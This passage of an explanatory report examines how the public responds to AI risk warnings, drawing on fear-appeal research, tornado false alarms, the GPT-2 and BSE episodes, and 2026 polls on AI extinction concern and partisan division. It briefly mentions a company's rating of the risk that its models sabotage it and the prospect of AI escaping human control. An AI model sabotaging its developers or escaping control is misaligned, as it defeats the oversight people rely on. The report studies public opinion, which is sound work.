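| Belief | Estimates of the danger rise further than the evidence in the warning justifies | New warnings barely change estimates, even when they contain new evidence |
| Emotion | Fear rises and stays high | Each warning frightens people less than the last |
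| Policy preference | People support measures that cost more than the risk justifies | Support for any measure stays flat or falls |
| Behavior | People take expensive precautions against a small danger | People ignore advice that would protect them |

Testing for overreaction requires a comparison group and a benchmark for how much people should have changed their estimates. To test whether people stop listening, researchers need to follow the same people through several warnings, ideally randomizing how many each person gets. None of the AI experiments described earlier did that, so most of the evidence comes from health campaigns and tornado warnings. Both predictions can be true, since someone might panic at the first warning and ignore the tenth.

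### Fear, persuasion and action

Health campaigns often use fear appeals, messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. Compared with milder messages or none, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior toward the recommendation by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary.

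Fear rose much more, by 1.00 standard deviation in the 71 samples (out of 248) where researchers measured it. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the fear appeal will be more frightened than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 76% of the time, but more persuaded only about 58% of the time. The two figures come from partly different studies, so the comparison is rough.

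If AI warnings work the same way, they will frighten people more than they change what people want or do. Roniger's experiment fits this pattern. The fearful article raised perceived risk more than the hopeful one did, but it did not produce significantly more support for regulation. But the meta-analysis measured persuasion, not accuracy, so a message that exaggerated a danger and scared people into a needless precaution would count as a success.

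Messages that stressed only how severe the harm would be had no clear effect on behavior (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.42), but messages that also stressed people's personal risk did (0.24 to 0.63). Very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples tested this. An agency may therefore gain little by making an AI warning as frightening as possible.

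Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they told people that they could do something effective about the danger (0.43 compared with 0.21). A smoker can quit, but someone who reads that an AI executive expects a 25% chance of disaster has no equivalent step to take. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes a theory that people who feel both threatened and powerless try to control their fear instead of the danger, for example by avoiding the message or playing it down. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages that didn't tell people they could act effectively did not backfire on average.

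Other researchers are more skeptical of fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute in which Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and other opponents say they make people defensive. Evidence on actual behavior can also be limited. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, but only one measured whether people got vaccinated. That study found no difference in tetanus vaccination between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and those who saw one without.

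There is even less evidence on what people do after an AI warning. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, nearly 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that young adults have become more negative about AI despite adopting it. Neither finding suggests panic, but people could also overreact by quietly avoiding useful AI tools, which these studies did not examine.

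Polls can also make people's beliefs look more exaggerated than they are. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they know had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios comments that research suggests the actual share of job losses is smaller, but many people can know the same unemployed person. If 1% of workers had lost their jobs to AI and each respondent knew 30 workers, about 26% would know someone affected (1 − 0.99^30). The 27% might still be too high, because people often can't tell why an employer let someone go, but it doesn't imply that young people think AI has taken a quarter of all jobs.

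### How long one message lasts

A single warning is unlikely to cause lasting overreaction if its effect disappears within days. Tannenbaum and colleagues grouped studies by the time between the message and the measurement, and separated messages that mentioned death from those that did not.

| Time since the message | Effect if the message mentioned death | Effect if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.16 (70 samples) | 0.34 (124 samples) |
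| 1 to 14 days | 0.79 (5 samples) | 0.02 (18 samples) |
| More than 14 days | 0.35 (14 samples) | 0.46 (13 samples) |

The effects do not shrink steadily with time, and the largest one comes from only five samples. But the rows describe different studies with different messages, so they can't show how one person's reaction changes over time. Researchers who wait weeks to measure an effect may also have used stronger messages.

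Studies of political persuasion have tracked the fading more directly, with mixed results. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomly varied when and how heavily a candidate for governor advertised in different parts of Texas. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but only briefly. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read opinion articles and found that the articles still affected their views a month later. Perhaps people remember an argument longer than an advertisement. If so, the effect of a news headline about an AI warning may fade quickly, while a long essay by a company's chief executive may have a lasting effect on the few people who finish it.

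How quickly a warning's effect fades also determines whether repeated warnings add up. Suppose people hear a warning every week, and each one raises their estimate of the danger by 2 percentage points. Measured just after the latest warning, their estimates will level off about 2.2 points above where they started if the effect halves every two days, and about 5.2 points above if it halves every ten days. Both figures assume that the tenth warning works as well as the first, which people who worry about complacency doubt.

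### Is support for a pause an overreaction?

After the warnings of September 2026, most Americans wanted to slow AI development. Whether that is an overreaction depends on which estimate of the risk is used as the benchmark and on what a slowdown would achieve.

Someone who trusts the superforecasters' 2022 median, a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, could argue that a pause gives up large and fairly certain benefits to avoid an unlikely disaster. A critic who trusts AI researchers' median of 5% could reply that no other industry could keep operating with a risk that high. The researchers' figure also covers permanent disempowerment, but for illustration we can treat both figures as the chance of extinction.

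Suppose a one-year pause would delay medical advances that would have prevented 3 million deaths that year, 5% of the world's roughly 60 million. The table shows how many deaths the pause would avoid on average, assuming a world population of 8 billion.

| Chance of extinction | If the pause removes a tenth of the risk | If the pause removes a hundredth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3 million | 0.3 million |
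| 5% (AI researchers) | 40 million | 4 million |

Under these invented assumptions, the pause is clearly worthwhile in one case, slightly worthwhile in another, about break-even in a third and a bad idea in the fourth. So two people who agree about the risk can disagree about whether the public is overreacting, because one expects a pause to make AI safer and the other expects it to change little. The calculation leaves out the interests of future generations, which would strengthen the case for a pause, and the possibility that less careful developers would use the time to catch up, which would weaken it.

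People's support for a policy also depends on the alternatives. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants more regulation, describes a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose an outright ban on more powerful AI. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% chose a ban and 66% chose the standards. So at least two-thirds of those who preferred a ban to no regulation did not choose it over standards. That looks more like people choosing a ban because it was the only regulation offered than like panic, though the group chose the questions.

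Some support for a pause may also have little to do with warnings, since people were already turning against AI over jobs and electricity bills.

### False alarms

The best-studied reason people stop listening is that earlier warnings were wrong. American tornado warnings are useful for testing this because they are frequent and forecasters soon know whether a tornado touched down. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a national false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed, of 74% over the previous five years.

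*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false alarm ratios between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios, even after the economists adjusted for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Because the study measured casualties, it can't show directly that people ignored the warnings.

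Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by phone about what they had done during 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of the event. Their regression implies that residents of a county with a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher than another's had about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

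People did not seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% gave their area a 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of how often false alarms happen, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. People who thought false alarms were more common were no less likely to act. Perhaps people learn from neighbors to take sirens less seriously without counting the errors, or the counties may have differed in some other way. Everyone in a county shares the same ratio, so the study in effect compares 17 events rather than 804 people. Only 11% of the households that the researchers tried to reach took part.

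*Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022), however, cites one study that found no effect of false alarms on people's intentions to shelter and another in which people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to report taking action. Demuth and colleagues also interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia in January 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had no safe place to go. Neither of the mobile-home parks where people died had a storm shelter. Someone who counted only how many people took shelter could easily have mistaken this for complacency. We can't know from the interviews what the people who died were thinking, but the survivors' accounts show that inaction is weak evidence of disbelief.

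Forecasters can't issue fewer warnings without missing more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had raised their warning threshold, which reduced false alarms but gave people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading false alarms for missed tornadoes, or the reverse.

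A warning that comes to nothing may be only weak evidence against the person who gave it. Suppose an AI expert warns of several independent dangers and gives each a 10% chance of causing harm within a year. A listener thinks the expert is equally likely to be well calibrated or an alarmist, in which case the true chance of each is 0.1%. If one warning comes to nothing, the listener's estimate of the chance that the expert is well calibrated should fall only from 50% to 47%. If 20 come to nothing, it should fall to 11%. Dismissing the expert after the first quiet year is therefore an overreaction, but it is also a mistake never to revise one's view.

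PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes experiments in which people trusted tornado warnings more when they included a probability. But the most serious AI warnings won't be settled for years, so for now critics who want an example of an AI false alarm have to look to older and smaller warnings. Evan Hubinger, for example, estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which is compatible with nothing happening by 2036.

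### GPT-2

Critics often use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019, as an example. OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in AbuAssar, *OpenAI's GPT-2*), and it released a much smaller version instead. People later summarized this as OpenAI calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", which sounds more definite than what the company said.

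According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), OpenAI switched to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions of GPT-2 in May 2019 and published the full model that November. By then, the harms OpenAI feared had not appeared and alternatives were available.

Skeptics had doubted the danger from the start. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* called the model's fake news story about the theft of nuclear material "Impressive, not terrifying." Others thought the announcement was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. That argument was still in use seven years later, in July 2026, when Thickstun's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* cited GPT-2 to argue that investors take OpenAI's talk of danger as a sign of how powerful its technology is.

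Defenders reply that OpenAI was testing a procedure for handling risky research, and did not predict a disaster. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told Congress in June 2019 that staged release was a prototype for responsible norms. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay achieved little because others could easily copy the work, but might set a useful precedent.

When Trainor and colleagues asked interviewees to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. OpenAI's GPT-2 warning was a false alarm in the first sense, since little came of the concern. Whether it was one in the second sense depends on how likely misuse looked in February 2019, and OpenAI gave no probability. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that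 the company later stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That doesn't settle the question, because a critic could take the change as an admission that the original fear was exaggerated, while someone more worried could see it as the company becoming less careful.

The GPT-2 episode doesn't seem to have made experts ignore later warnings. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The developer Simon Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution to be "warranted" this time. The Decoder notes that other security researchers had independently seen AI tools become much better at finding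 flaws. These researchers had evidence they could check, which OpenAI's critics lacked in 2019. Most of the public probably never heard of GPT-2, so the episode is a poor test of whether false alarms make ordinary people stop listening.

### Reassurance that proves wrong

People can also become complacent because officials tell them there is little to worry about. If the officials are wrong, the public may distrust whatever they say next. A well-documented example is the British government's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which spread among cattle in the 1980s.

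In 1989 an expert committee led by Richard Southwood judged it "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health, but added that the implications would be "extremely serious" if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance without the caveat. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably passed to people and caused a new, fatal brain disease. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain. Beef sales fell sharply after the announcement, and the EU banned exports of British beef.

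The public inquiry into BSE reported in 2000 that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. The inquiry concluded that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and that the disease had also damaged confidence in government statements about risk. This was the inquiry's judgment rather than a measurement of the same people's trust before and after the 1996 announcement, and other scandals of the 1990s also damaged trust in the government.

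Shoppers who gave up beef in 1996 took a reasonable precaution, given what people knew then. Scientists could not rule out many thousands of deaths, and the people who had said that beef was safe had just admitted a grave error. The shoppers may look as if they overreacted because the disease has killed only about one in 330,000 people in Britain.

Tornado research offers some statistical support for the inquiry's view. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents of one region and found that those who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a future warning. A missed tornado resembles a failed reassurance, because people who receive no warning assume they are safe. However, the survey asked about a hypothetical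 warning, and people who already distrusted the agency may have been quicker to notice its mistakes.

AI companies' ratings could fail in the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Like the Southwood committee, it included a qualification that a headline could easily leave out. If one of those models later caused serious harm, people who remembered only "very low" would feel misled, even if the rating had fairly summarized the evidence.

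### Repetition without error

Habituation means responding less to something because it has become familiar. Unlike the effect of false alarms, it can happen even if every warning is correct, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Schneier (2012), in *The Problem of False Alarms*, quotes the meteorologist Mike Smith's claim that, before a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, constant sirens had trained people there not to act. Many of those sirens had been false alarms, so even if Smith is right, we can't tell how much of the problem came from repetition.

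Three experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection varied how many times people saw a frightening message. In one from 1969, the effect was 0.37 after one exposure and 0.10 after several. In one from 1973, the effects were 0.22, 0.06 and −0.10 after one, two and three exposures. In the third, from 1977, the frightening message did worse than a milder one after one exposure and worse still after several. All three point toward habituation, but each result comes from only 27 to 60 people, too few to rule out chance.

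People may respond less to a repeated warning because it tells them nothing new, rather than because they have become complacent. Someone who raised their risk estimate from 5% to 10% after reading a good argument shouldn't raise it again after reading the same argument a week later. In a 1974 experiment, frightening messages about marijuana had no measurable effect on the intentions of people who didn't use it, while a message about a fictional drug had a very large effect (1.66 standard deviations). People already had opinions about marijuana, but everything they knew about the fictional drug came from the message. The newcomers at the Harvard book talk may have changed their estimates most for a similar reason.

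Concern about AI fell and then rose again in Gallup's polls, whereas habituation alone would produce a steady decline. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The early decline may mean that people got used to warnings, or that they tried AI tools and found them harmless.

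### Expecting extinction but voting on something else

The strongest apparent evidence of complacency about AI comes from The Argument's poll of registered voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top issues. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These figures are rough because the percentages are rounded, but expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have had little to do with whether voters treated it as a priority.

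There are at least four possible explanations:

- Voters hold the belief weakly, and would not bet much on the answer they gave the pollster.
- They feel helpless, and see no point in prioritizing a danger that they can't reduce.
- They think extinction is a long way off.
- They believe it but care more about other problems, such as the cost of living.

An early study provides a partial test. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI scientists and company leaders, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fit several.

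| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common answer supports the explanation that people have other priorities. Among younger people, 43% gave this answer, compared with 28% of older people, and many respondents mentioned climate change. But the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war encouraged this answer. Several respondents objected only to the comparison, and someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war can still think it is very dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also give little reason to think that worry about one AI risk reduces worry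 about another, so AI may rank low mainly because a top-two question forces people to choose.

The "not yet" answers support the explanation based on time. Many respondents seemed to assume that if AI couldn't cause extinction in 2023, nobody needed to worry about it in 2023. One pointed out that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. That reason has become much weaker as AI has improved, but AI still ranked low in 2026. Some voters may now think the danger is closer but not close enough to affect how they vote.

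Helplessness is not among the themes, but the study was unlikely to find it, because the researchers analyzed only the answers of people who disagreed with the statement. People who think that AI will destroy humanity and that nothing can stop it would probably have agreed. For the same reason, the study can't directly explain the views of the 25%. Nearly a quarter of the people who disagreed said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, which is the opposite of what those voters believe. The participants were also Prolific volunteers, the researchers did not adjust their answers to match the population, and people don't always know their own reasons. Still, Axios sees fatalism in young Americans' views of AI, and the tornado survivors with nowhere to shelter show how helplessness can look like indifference.

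Poll results vary widely with question wording, which supports the idea that voters hold the belief weakly. In 2023, the share of Americans who seemed to expect extinction from AI ranged from 4% to 44%, depending on how pollsters asked. If many of the 27% were guessing or expressing a general dislike of AI, they weren't being complacent when they ranked it low, because they never really held the belief that would make it urgent. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, likewise said that public opinion on AI is still forming and that nothing about it is stable.

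Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Most voters in the poll opposed banning automation, except in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries where workers are already most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, which was unpopular in advance but hurt Republicans far more than the polls had suggested once it happened. Voters may already be starting to care more about AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January and found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, but had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

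## Do warnings divide the public along party lines?

As voters care more about AI, politicians have more reason to take sides on it. A warning could then raise estimates of the danger among one party's supporters and lower them among the other's. The national average might barely move, so a pollster who looked only at the average would miss the effect.

In September 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans on most poll questions. This gap alone doesn't show that warnings divide people, because the parties may have differed before anyone warned them.

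### A gap and a widening gap

To test whether a warning widened a gap, researchers compare how far each party moved:

widening = (change among Democrats) − (change among Republicans)

In an experiment, the change is the difference in answers between people who read the warning and people who did not. The example figures are invented and show the share of each group who think an AI catastrophe is likely.

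| | Read no warning | Read the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 45% | 57% | +12 |
| Republicans | 30% | 34% | +4 |
| Gap | 15 points | 23 points | +8 |

The warning caused only 8 points of the 23-point gap, and the other 15 were already there. A poll of people who had all read the warning would show the full gap but not how much of it the warning caused.

Researchers need a large sample to detect a difference in how the parties respond to a warning. If each of the four groups had 500 people, the margin of error on the 8-point difference would be about 8.4 points, so the result could be due to chance. The same 2,000 people would give a margin of about 4 points on the warning's overall effect. An experiment that can detect the overall effect may therefore be too small to show whether the warning divides the parties.

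The formula can also mislead if Republicans were initially the more worried party, as they were on AI until recently. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that between 2023 and June 2025, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI's growing use rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans. The gap between the parties shrank from 13 points to 1, but the formula gives 5 − (−9) = 14 points, which looks like a lot of polarization. So researchers also have to check the size of the gap before and after.

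### The parties in September 2026

In YouGov's poll of September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Landymore reports that in a Politico poll taken a few days earlier, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

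Two more polls from that month asked about policy. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, gives party figures from the late-September AP-NORC poll. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether people put safety or innovation first.

| Question | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
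| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Pause AI development (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Keep building powerful AI for its benefits (Politico) | 28% | 40% | −12 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |

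The size of the gap depends heavily on the question, partly because pollsters count different answers. In Politico's poll, Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity "almost certain", so the 10-point gap must come from people who chose "significant" or "moderate". YouGov's figures include only people who chose "very serious", and they cover all of AI's risks, not just the risk to human survival.

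Landymore concludes that Americans largely agree the threat is real but are split on how to tackle it. Politico's figures only weakly support this. The gap between the two candidates' voters was 10 points on risk and 14 points on pausing. If the poll reached about 700 voters for each candidate, each gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the difference between the gaps could be due to chance.

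There is better evidence that the parties differ most when AI affects an issue they already disagree about. According to Fortune, most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats put more on the environment. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

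Even on the environment, AI divides the parties less than older industries do. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), describes a poll in which Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about AI and several industries known for their greenhouse gas emissions. The gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

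### Has the gap grown?

YouGov asked in 2023 and again in September 2026 whether people were concerned that AI could end humanity, but it reports the results by ideology instead of party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results by party from two surveys a few months apart, and 93% of the people in the first also answered the second.

| Question | Dates | Democrats | Republicans | Gap before and after |
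|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could end humanity (YouGov, liberals and conservatives) | 2023 to September 2026 | 42% to 61% | 45% to 44% | 3 to 17 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Early spring to early summer 2026 | 45% to 41% | 38% to 36% | 7 to 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Same | 77% to 80% | 53% to 58% | 24 to 22 |
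| Oppose new data centers in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Same | 57% to 69% | 39% to 54% | 18 to 15 |

The YouGov result is the clearest sign of polarization over AI risk. Liberals' concern rose by 19 points and conservatives' fell by 1, a difference of 20 points. Even if each poll had included only 300 people from each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The starting point is also plausible. According to *Poll* (2023), a report by the Florida radio station WIOD on another YouGov survey, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed in August 2023 that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

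In Annenberg's surveys, by contrast, the party gap shrank slightly on all three questions, although changes this small could be chance. Each survey included about 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans, so the margin of error on a change in the gap is roughly 10 points, or somewhat less because most respondents took both surveys. Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, which shows that Republicans can turn against part of the AI industry as quickly as Democrats.

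Neither comparison isolates the effect of the warnings of September 2026, because Annenberg's second survey ended in July and YouGov's polls are three years apart. The change of president between YouGov's polls may have affected the answers. In Pew's data from March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. People who expect regulation to work will give lower estimates of the danger, so the parties' estimates could differ even if they agreed about the technology.

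The change of president can't be the whole explanation, because the share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while a Democrat was president.

Experience with AI may also contribute. In a March 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of very conservative Americans said they regularly used AI, compared with 18% of very liberal ones. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so we can't tell how much of this difference comes from using it.

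Democrats and Republicans may have split more recently over whether AI is developing too fast. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought so, a 9-point gap. In the AP-NORC poll in September, the gap was about 25 points, almost entirely because fewer Republicans agreed. Between the two polls, President Trump opposed calls for a slowdown, and his supporters may have followed him. But different organizations ran the polls, and AP-NORC's figure for the whole country was also lower, so the drop among Republicans may not be real.

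### What happened when people read a politician's statement

Of these studies, the experiment by Battiston and colleagues comes closest to testing whether political messages about AI divide people. In it, politicians without a party label talked about AI and jobs, before American party leaders had said much about either.

The researchers registered their plan in advance and finished the main survey, in the United States, Germany and Italy, just before the American election of 2024. They first tested people's knowledge, paying a small reward for correct answers. Only about 12% of the comparison group knew roughly how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers, and most guessed too high. Asked whether large language models work by prediction, by following fixed rules or by replicating the human brain, about 24% correctly chose prediction. When respondents were then asked how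 AI would affect jobs, 66% of the comparison group expected it to reduce them.

The political statements contained forecasts and promises but no data. The pessimistic one predicted worse working conditions, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and the optimistic one promised not to let "misplaced fears" stop technology. People had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, picked policies they liked, and chose whether to sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition.

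The statements mostly moved people away from their prior beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among those who were initially optimistic. This is the opposite of polarization, in which each side becomes more committed to its existing view. The effects also did not differ significantly between left-wing, centrist and right-wing respondents. The messages therefore did not detectably widen the political gap, though an effect of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

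Battiston and colleagues go further and conclude that the statements reduced polarization, which they measured by how many people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition instead of the balanced one. Among people willing to sign a petition, the balanced statement raised the share choosing the balanced one by 6.1 percentage points, and the optimistic statement raised it by 3.9. Across the whole sample, however, the balanced statement raised support for the balanced petition by only 1.3 points, which is not statistically significant, and lowered support for the optimistic petition by 3.4. The balanced petition's share grew mainly because fewer people wanted to sign the others, and people who decline to sign a petition have not necessarily become more moderate.

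The statements did, however, increase polarization among people over 65, people neither working nor studying, people with negative feelings about technology, and people whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. The researchers tested many subgroups, so some of these results may be due to chance, but people over 65 are worth testing again because older people vote more than younger ones.

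The effects on policy views did not last. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the same people about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed significantly in how much they wanted politicians to intervene (p = 0.80).

Battiston and colleagues offer several reasons why AI had not yet polarized voters:

- Party leaders had rarely taken strong positions on it. AI and automation took up little space in leaders' Facebook posts or in the main parties' election programs.
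- Nobody knew who would gain and who would lose, so parties did not know which voters to target.
- Most people held fairly moderate views, which gave populist parties little reason to campaign on extreme ones.
- Talking about AI could backfire, since the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign a petition at all.

The first reason matters most here because it can change quickly, and the experiment can't show what would happen if it did. The politician was fictitious and had no party, so readers could judge the statement only by its content. If the same words had come from Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, many might have reacted to the name.

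### How leaders turn a technical risk into a party position

Few people have time to study whether an AI model could escape human control, so relying on politicians they trust is a sensible shortcut. Political scientists call the signals from these politicians elite cues or party cues. Supporters of both parties reach the same conclusion when the parties' leaders agree, but opposite conclusions when the leaders disagree, even if everyone has read the same warning.

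Geoffrey Cohen showed how strong party cues can be in *Party over Policy* (2003), a set of experiments on welfare reform. Without party information, liberals preferred a generous program and conservatives a strict one. When Cohen told them which party's lawmakers supported a program, people tended to favor the one their own party supported, even if it went against their ideology. They also tended to deny that the party label had influenced them.

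Researchers could easily apply this design to AI by randomly attributing the same warning about loss of control to a Democratic senator, a Republican senator, senators from both parties, or nobody. If Republicans' risk estimates fell when the warning came from a Democrat, and Democrats' fell when it came from a Republican, the party label alone would be dividing people. None of the AI experiments described earlier attached a party label to a message.

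Climate change is the best-studied example of a technical risk that came to divide the public along party lines. In *A Widening Gap* (2008), Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright used Gallup polls to show that in the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and about two-fifths of Republicans said so. The scientific evidence grew stronger over that decade, so it can't explain why Republicans became less likely to agree.

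In late 1997, early in the partisan split over climate change, President Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for action before the Kyoto treaty negotiations. *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate about Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000), by Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser, compared national surveys from before and after the debate. Average opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved toward the administration's view and strong Republicans did not, so the gap between them widened.

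Researchers disagree about whose cues mattered most. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins tracked American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 in *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), and found that politicians' statements and votes had much more influence than extreme weather or scientific information. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republicans were partly reacting against Democrats, who appeared in climate news more often than Republican skeptics. If they are right, a warning could divide the public even if no Republican leader disputed it, just because Democrats kept repeating it.

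People may also reject a warning because they dislike the remedy. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay had people read the same prediction of rising global temperature, paired with either government regulation or a free-market solution. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the prediction when it came with regulation, compared with 55% when it came with the free-market solution. AI warnings often come with a call for regulation or a slowdown, so some readers may doubt the danger because they object to the proposal.

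### What American leaders are telling their supporters

President Trump has given the clearest signal so far by opposing a slowdown in AI development. That is a position on policy, and a person can hold it while thinking AI might destroy humanity, if they fear that a Chinese system would be no safer. If Republicans follow Trump, their support for slowing down should fall before their estimates of the danger do. The drop in the share of Republicans who say AI is moving too fast, if real, would fit this. On climate change, the parties eventually came to disagree about the facts as well.

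By mid-September, most Republicans were not following Trump on AI as they did on other subjects. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. While 73% said they cared more about safety than innovation, only 28% thought Trump did. Many Republicans therefore either disagreed with the president or had not yet thought about his position. The 42% who weren't sure are the most likely to be influenced by a clearer cue.

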